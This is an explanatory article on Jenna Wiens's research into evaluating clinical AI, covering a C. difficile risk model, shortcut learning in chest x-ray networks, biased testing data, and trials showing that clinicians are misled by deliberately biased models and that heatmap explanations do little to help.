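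The two years differed in more than the use of the model. The share of stays related to COVID-19 fell from 6.4% in the first year to 2.4% in the second, while the share of patients with a recent earlier hospitalization rose from 26.1% to 33.7%. The team matched each stay in the second year to a similar one from the first to account for these differences.

Without adjustment, the infection rate rose from about 5.0 per 10,000 patient-days before (127 infections in 255,017 patient-days) to 5.7 after (148 in 261,892). With matching, it fell very slightly. The adjustment is reasonable, since the later patients were at higher risk, but the comparison depends on how good the matching is, and Tang and colleagues accept that some bias may remain.

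The antibiotic result has the same weakness, because other efforts to improve prescribing were under way at the hospital. But use of piperacillin-tazobactam fell by 16.8% (8.0% to 24.6%) among patients the model flagged and didn't change significantly among the others. This makes the result more convincing, because a general change in prescribing would probably have affected both groups.

The study does not rule out that the bundle prevented some infections. The team had expected a 95% chance of detecting a reduction if the bundle was at least 30% effective. But the bundle could directly help only patients the model flagged, and at this threshold it flagged about 31% of those who later became infected. Preventing 30% of those infections would lower the overall rate by about 9%, or 0.5 per 10,000 patient-days. The confidence interval easily includes a fall of that size, as well as a rise.

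The design also can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the extra attention patients received, because the hospital had neither the flags nor the bundle in the first period and both in the second. To measure the model's own contribution, researchers would have to compare these results with those of the same pharmacists and physicians working from a simpler list of high-risk patients.

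A randomised trial would have accounted for the differences between years. Tang and colleagues decided against randomising patients because *C. difficile* spreads, so protecting one patient can change another's risk. Randomising wards had a similar problem, because staff and patients move between wards and would take new habits with them.

### The 2019 roadmap

Wiens had already described this difficulty in 2019. In *Do no harm*, published in *Nature Medicine*, Wiens, Saria and Goldenberg and ten coauthors set out a roadmap for bringing machine learning into health care, in seven steps:

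1. Choose the right problem. Researchers should work with clinicians and others from the start, instead of picking a question because labelled data happen to exist. A model that predicts death in intensive care may score well by recognising end-of-life care, which tells staff nothing new.
2. Develop a useful solution. This means finding out how, when and why staff recorded the data, and whether the data represent the patients for whom the model is intended.
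3. Consider the ethical implications. A model that predicts who should get surgery, for example, may favour people who could afford it in the past.
4. Evaluate the model rigorously, using measures that suit its clinical purpose and asking experts to look for implausible reasoning.
5. Report the results thoughtfully, including where the model applies and where it doesn't.
6. Deploy responsibly. The model should first run silently on live data while experts check its errors, and only then enter clinical studies.
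7. Bring it to market, with regulators' requirements in mind from early on.

A model of *C. difficile* risk illustrates the fourth step. Clinicians reviewed the drugs it associated with high risk and found oral vancomycin, which doctors use to treat the infection. The model had partly learned to recognise patients whose doctors already suspected the infection. Training only on data from at least two days before the diagnosis, as in the 2012 study, fixed the problem.

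The roadmap also recommends the number needed to benefit, which is the number of patients a model must flag to find one true case, multiplied by the number of true cases staff must treat for one patient to benefit. In Michigan's silent test, the model flagged about 38 patients for each true case. If the bundle prevented 30% of infections, staff would have to treat about 3.3 true cases to prevent one. They would therefore apply the bundle to roughly 128 flagged patients for each infection prevented.

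Wiens and colleagues wrote that randomised trials are often the cleanest test, but thought it impractical to randomise patients when a tool changes how staff work. They suggested either a before-and-after study that corrects for the season or a stepped-wedge trial, which introduces the tool to one unit after another. Michigan ran the model silently for a year and then did a before-and-after study. A stepped-wedge trial would also have faced the problem of staff moving between wards.

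### Asking whether patients benefit

By 2026 hospitals needed much less persuading to adopt predictive tools. ICT&health's *AI in healthcare* (2026) cites a 2025 study led by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota, which found that about 65% of US hospitals had adopted AI-assisted predictive tools. Only two-thirds of those hospitals had checked the tools for accuracy, and fewer had checked for bias.

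On 21 April 2026 *Nature Medicine* published *Is AI actually improving healthcare?*, by Anna Goldenberg (University of Toronto) and Wiens. According to *Viewpoint* in Becker's Hospital Review, they argue that most research measures how algorithms perform on past or tightly controlled data, partly because funders favour novelty and performance figures over evaluating clinical effects. They call for more randomised and prospective studies, attention to outcomes that matter to patients, monitoring after deployment, and stronger standards for reporting and regulation.

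Clinicians' approval of a tool doesn't establish that it is beneficial either. ICT&health reports that Wiens gives the example of AI scribes, which listen to consultations and write the notes. Early evidence suggests that scribes reduce paperwork and burnout, and doctors like them. Much less is known about whether they change how doctors think through a case, or how medical students learn to do so. Wiens had reason to take such effects seriously because she had worked on a 2023 trial in which faulty AI advice made clinicians less accurate.

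Wiens developed the argument in an interview with MIT Technology Review on 24 April. The University of Michigan's *Health-care AI is here. We don't know if it actually helps patients* describes its subject as the importance of evaluating AI instead of "just blindly adopting" it. This was a change of emphasis after years in which researchers had tried to convince clinicians that machine learning was worth using. In 2017 Wiens had told MIT Technology Review that not using hospital data had the bigger downside. Wiens still expects AI to improve care but objects to adopting it faster than anyone measures the results.

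Regulatory approval does little to show whether AI devices benefit patients. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports on a review of 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised. Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, and researchers had tested just three on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission.

### The cost of waiting for proof

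The strongest reply is that waiting also harms patients. The cardiologist Eric Topol argues along these lines in *The Paradox of Medical AI Implementation*, saying that hospitals leave valuable information unused when they don't apply validated AI to scans they already take. James B. Meigs argued in City Journal in late 2025 that the benefits of medical AI already appear to outweigh the risks and that heavy regulation could do harm. But the City Journal newsletter quotes him as saying that "precise estimates of its benefits are hard to come by", which is close to Wiens's complaint.

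There is also more trial evidence than one would expect from the FDA figures. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a systematic review from October 2026, covers 54 randomised trials, of which 74.1% favoured AI. That percentage reflects only the direction of the results, and the size of the benefit varied widely. The review also includes organisational outcomes, so a favourable result may not mean healthier patients. Ten of the 14 trials of prediction and decision support were favourable. In the neutral or mixed ones, the AI often interrupted clinicians with alerts that required a response, much as happened in Michigan's ten units.

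Large trials are possible in some settings. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a randomised trial in Kenya of a tool that checks clinicians' work. The trial covered nearly 10,000 patient encounters at 16 clinics.

Rare infections are much harder to study. By a rough calculation, a before-and-after study would need about 1,700 infections in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a 9% fall, and Michigan has fewer than 200 a year. Each period would have to last around a decade, and the patients, the staff and the model would all change in that time. A trial across many hospitals could be faster, but with the 2018 study's approach, each hospital would first need its own model and a reliable live feed.

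## Research with Michael Sjoding on models that mislead clinicians

Michael Sjoding is an associate professor in Michigan's Division of Pulmonary and Critical Care who specialises in lung disease and intensive care, according to University of Michigan Health's *Michael William Sjoding, MD, MSc*. He has master's-level training in biostatistics and clinical study design. A career grant, described in NIH's *Data-Driven Identification of the Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome*, then gave him time to learn data science.

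Wiens and Michael Sjoding first published together in 2019, according to her University of Michigan publication list. They were co-senior authors of a paper that year on predicting which patients will develop acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. Generally, Wiens's students build the models, while Sjoding and other physicians supply the clinical problem and help establish each patient's actual diagnosis. NIH's *Human-AI Collaborations to Improve Accuracy and Mitigate Bias in Acute Dyspnea Diagnosis* lists Sjoding as the leader of the federal grant that funded their best-known experiment.

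Much of their work concerns acute respiratory failure. Its common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient can have any combination of them. Doctors treat pneumonia with antibiotics, heart failure with diuretics to remove fluid, and COPD with steroids. They often get the first treatment wrong, so a good model could help, though a bad one could seriously harm patients.

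### Shortcuts in chest x-rays

Chest x-rays show body fat, bone density and implanted devices as well as disease. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) asked whether a model would use such details as shortcuts. Sarah Jabbour was then a student in Wiens's department. The team used two large public collections of x-rays, along with x-rays from 1,296 patients with respiratory failure. At least two clinicians had reviewed each of these patients' hospital charts and images to determine the diagnosis.

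They first trained convolutional neural networks, a type of model that learns its own visual features, to identify personal attributes from x-rays. Among the 1,296 patients, the networks identified sex with an AUROC of 0.96, a body mass index (BMI) of 30 or more with 0.91, and the presence of a pacemaker with 0.97. For age, the AUROC was 0.72 in the hospital's own patients. The figure above 0.90 in the paper's summary applies only to the public collections.

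The next experiment tested whether a network would use these attributes to diagnose disease. The team built training sets in which heart failure and one attribute always went together. For example, every patient with heart failure was of one sex and every patient without it was of the other. They then tested the network on 111 patients in whom heart failure and the attribute were unrelated. With sex as the shortcut, the AUROC was 0.66, compared with 0.81 for a network trained on balanced data. Performance fell for every attribute except the pacemaker, which few patients had.

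The team's remedy was to train the network in two stages. A network of this kind can be written as $f(e(X;\theta);w)$. The encoder $e$ contains most of the parameters, $\theta$, and turns the x-ray $X$ into 1,024 numbers. The last layer $f$ combines those numbers, using the weights $w$, into a probability of disease. In the first stage, the team trained the whole network to recognise pneumonia ($y_s$), using data in which pneumonia was unrelated to the attribute:

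$$\theta^{*}, w_s^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta,\,w} \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(f(e(X_i;\theta);w),\, y_{s,i}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far a prediction is from the correct label. In the second stage, they kept the encoder fixed, discarded the pneumonia weights, and learned new weights for heart failure ($y_t$) from the skewed data:

$$w_t^{*} = \arg\min_{w} \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(f(e(X_i;\theta^{*});w),\, y_{t,i}\big)$$

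The second stage can give more or less weight to features the encoder already detects, such as fluid in the lungs, but it can't train the encoder to detect signs of age. When heart failure was associated with older age in the training data, ordinary training gave an AUROC of 0.66 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.77) and the two-stage method gave 0.84 (0.73 to 0.92).

Pretraining on the public collections also exposed the two-stage network to more x-rays. The extra data doesn't explain the whole gain, since networks with the same pretraining did worse when the team then retrained every layer on the skewed data.

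The remedy requires a second disease that shares visible signs with the first, and data on that disease with little of the same skew. When the team deliberately skewed the pneumonia data heavily too, most of the benefit disappeared. They also tested only one shortcut at a time, whereas a real hospital's data may contain many that nobody has identified.

*Mask of Truth* (2025) says that shortcuts in medical imaging still lead researchers to overestimate how good their models are, and that most methods for detecting shortcuts look for a single, known type of bias. In August 2026, *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* examined the same problem in a newer model.

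### Patients who are tested less often

Incorrect labels can also make a model inaccurate, as when researchers count untested patients as healthy. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) examines what happens when doctors test some groups less than others.

Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 patients from each of two groups, and 100 patients in each group have an infection. Doctors test 80% of the first group and 50% of the second, choosing patients at random. The tests find 80 infections in the first group and 50 in the second. If untested patients count as uninfected, the risk appears to be 8% in the first group and 5% in the second, although it is 10% in both.

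A model that can tell the groups apart will learn these false rates. If the hospital then tests only patients whose predicted risk is above 6%, it may stop testing the second group altogether, and that group will look even healthier in the hospital's next set of records.

The paper uses "disparate censorship" for any difference in testing rates between groups, which can be reasonable if one group is at lower risk. Undertesting means that patients at the same risk have different chances of getting a test. If $P_0(t \mid r)$ and $P_1(t \mid r)$ are the chances that patients with risk $r$ in groups 0 and 1 get tested, group 1 is undertested when

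$$\int_r \max\big(0,\; P_0(t \mid r) - P_1(t \mid r)\big)\,dr > 0$$

The expression adds up the gaps at every level of risk where group 1 gets fewer tests. Two groups can therefore have the same overall testing rate while one is undertested, for example if that group is sicker and should get more tests.

Undertesting doesn't always make a model less fair. If the groups have identical inputs to the model and the same risk of disease, the model can't treat them differently. Under the paper's simplified assumptions, the model also ranks patients from each group equally well when only the lower-risk group is undertested. The main worry is when doctors undertest a higher-risk group. Leaving race out of the model may not help, because other variables, such as how often someone has used health care, can carry much the same information.

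Wiens's earlier research also has this problem. Chang and colleagues cite her group's 2018 *C. difficile* study among the models that count untested patients as negative.

Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) compared how often Black and White adults received laboratory tests in the emergency departments of Michigan Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*. They paired visits by patients of the same age and sex who had the same main complaint and the same triage score, a nurse's rating of urgency. This left 141,510 visits at Michigan and 94,320 in Boston. In the table, a positive number means that White patients were tested more often.

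| Test | Difference in Boston, percentage points (95% CI) | Difference at Michigan, percentage points (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 1.7 (1.1 to 2.4) | 2.0 (1.6 to 2.5) |
| Metabolic panel | 1.5 (0.9 to 2.1) | 1.9 (1.4 to 2.4) |
| Blood culture | 0.9 (0.5 to 1.2) | 0.7 (0.4 to 1.1) |
| Troponin, a marker of heart damage | −2.1 (−2.6 to −1.6) | −2.2 (−2.7 to −1.8) |

Before matching, the gap in complete blood counts in Boston was 9.1 points, so differences in age, sex, complaint and urgency accounted for most of it. The remaining gap was small but similar at both hospitals. Blood cultures, which doctors use to find serious infections, matter most for the kind of model Wiens builds. In Boston, 10.3% of White patients and 9.5% of Black patients had a blood culture. This gap is much smaller than the one in the example above, but it could still bias a model's labels.

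The researchers couldn't tell whether Black patients got too few tests or White patients got too many. The troponin result shows that the gap isn't always in the same direction. They also didn't measure the effect of unequal testing on an actual model, which would require knowing the true condition of the untested patients. The evidence that unequal testing distorts models comes from the mathematics and simulations in the 2022 paper.

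In 2024, Chang and Wiens published a method that estimates the missing results instead of assuming they are all negative. In *Potential source of bias in AI models* (2025), Abu Hussein, Pradhan and colleagues extended the question to intensive care by examining which patients with sepsis get a lactate test.

### The 2023 trial of biased models

Clinicians could reduce the harm from a faulty model by noticing its mistakes and ignoring them. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, makes them less likely to do so. One proposed safeguard is to show clinicians how the model reached its answer. The US Food and Drug Administration had asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review it.

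Wiens, Sjoding and Jabbour tested this safeguard in a randomised experiment that JAMA published in December 2023. The Hospitalist reports that 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states took part between April 2022 and January 2023. Each read nine written cases about patients with acute respiratory failure. The cases included symptoms, examination findings, lab results and a chest x-ray, and the clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and COPD were each present.

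Clinicians reviewed the first two cases without AI, to establish a baseline. The next six cases came with predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. In the ninth, a hypothetical colleague gave advice. Clinicians were randomly assigned to see the predictions alone (231 people) or with explanations (226 people).

The explanations were heatmaps, coloured overlays on the x-ray marking the areas that had most influenced the model. The colour covered part of the lung when a pneumonia prediction was sound, but for a biased prediction it might cover bones outside the lungs, because the model was detecting age rather than pneumonia.

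Each clinician saw a model with one of three planted biases, according to the trial's registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*. One model always gave a high likelihood of heart failure for patients with a BMI of 30 or more, and another always gave a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The third predicted COPD whenever the image had been processed with a particular filter. Each model gave standard predictions for the other two diagnoses. All three biases resemble shortcuts from the 2020 x-ray study.

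The table gives the changes from baseline that The Hospitalist reports, and the accuracy they imply.

| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from baseline, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 |

The team had expected the heatmaps to recover some of the lost accuracy. Accuracy was 2.2 points higher with them, but the difference was not statistically significant. Wiens wrote on the group's research page that the explanations "do nothing to mitigate that harm". That slightly overstates the result, since a small benefit remains possible, but the heatmaps clearly didn't work as a safeguard.

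Wiens considers the finding important because the White House had emphasised explanations in its blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reported that federal regulators had announced rules a week earlier requiring developers to be more open about how they train clinical AI tools. Sjoding told Axios that helping clinicians understand a model was still a good aim, but wouldn't necessarily solve a systematic problem.

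The results also give a rough estimate of how often a model can be biased before it does more harm than good. If the effects were the same in practice, a model without heatmaps would lower overall accuracy once more than about one in five of its predictions were biased. With heatmaps, the limit would be about one in three. The true figures could be quite different, but the calculation shows why it matters how common a shortcut is among a hospital's patients.

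### How far the trial's results apply

The vignettes came from real patients, but the clinicians answered an online survey. They couldn't examine anyone, order another test or see how a patient responded to treatment, any of which might have exposed a wrong prediction. They also knew that no patient would suffer from a mistake, which may have made them less careful. The participants were younger than clinicians in general. Everyone did the cases without AI first, so practice or tiredness could account for some of the changes from baseline, though probably not for a fall of 11 points.

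The planted biases were extreme, and the heatmaps were meant to make them obvious. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice when the model focused entirely on irrelevant parts of the x-ray. Their failure suggests that subtler faults would be even harder to catch. But a model with a milder bias would be wrong less often, so the 11-point loss doesn't predict the effect of tools in ordinary use.

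Each biased model also overpredicted disease in the affected patients, and most of the lost accuracy came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that patients didn't have. Wiens's own example of the danger was a model that underpredicts disease. If doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women, a model may learn that women are at lower risk, and "if clinicians then rely on such a model, it could amplify existing bias", Wiens said in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Unequal testing would cause the same kind of error. The trial didn't test whether clinicians accept this error as readily as overprediction.

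Finally, the trial tested only one kind of explanation, the heatmap. A heatmap shows which parts of an image a model uses, but not what information it takes from them. A clinician has to work out that colour on the bones means the model is estimating age, and a plain sentence explaining this might have worked better.

Explanations may also be more useful to the people who build and check models than to a doctor making a diagnosis. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives the example of a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. Researchers who examined it found that a visit from a priest was among its strongest predictors that a patient would soon die. Wiens and Sjoding have kept working on explanations, and in 2024 they and Jabbour published a new method for explaining image models.

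Wiens discussed automation bias and shortcuts with Kirsten Bibbins-Domingo, the editor in chief of JAMA, in a February 2024 interview for the journal about how clinicians and AI could work together better.

### Hiding predictions that are likely to be wrong

If clinicians can't spot bad advice, a system could withhold outputs that are likely to be wrong and ask the clinician to decide alone, an approach called selective prediction. Researchers had mostly evaluated it in simulations, which assumed that when an output was withheld, clinicians would act as if there were no AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians in nine states. Sjoding and Wiens were again joint senior authors.

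Each clinician worked through nine written patient cases, the first three without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw all of the model's predictions, right or wrong. The remaining 134 saw only the correct predictions, and a message that the model "defers to you" replaced the wrong ones. Before starting, this second group had to tick a box confirming that a withheld prediction did not indicate whether the patient had the disease.

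The main results cover the diagnoses for which the system judged the AI's prediction potentially harmful. Without AI, clinicians decided correctly whether to give the treatment 62% of the time (95% confidence interval 47% to 75%). When they saw the wrong predictions, their accuracy fell to 50% (36% to 65%). Hiding the predictions restored part of the lost accuracy.

However, when the AI deferred to them, clinicians left significantly more patients without a treatment they needed than when they worked without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. Perhaps they took the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, even though they had confirmed that it wasn't one. In acute respiratory failure, leaving out a needed treatment may be more harmful than giving an unnecessary one, so higher overall accuracy doesn't guarantee safer care.

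The experiment also tested selective prediction under favorable conditions. The researchers knew every patient's diagnosis and used it to hide all the wrong predictions. To make the test more realistic, they also hid a few correct ones, which made up about 11% of the hidden predictions. A hospital's system would have to guess which predictions were wrong, and would miss some. However, wrong predictions were more common in the experiment than they would be in practice, because the team chose half of the AI-assisted cases to include at least one prediction that the system would withhold.

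By 2026 researchers were asking similar questions about AI that takes part in consultations. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians interviewed simulated patients by voice, and some physicians received live suggestions from an AI assistant. The researchers expected the assistant to improve diagnosis overall, but also to make physicians more likely to submit a wrong diagnosis when the AI had suggested it.
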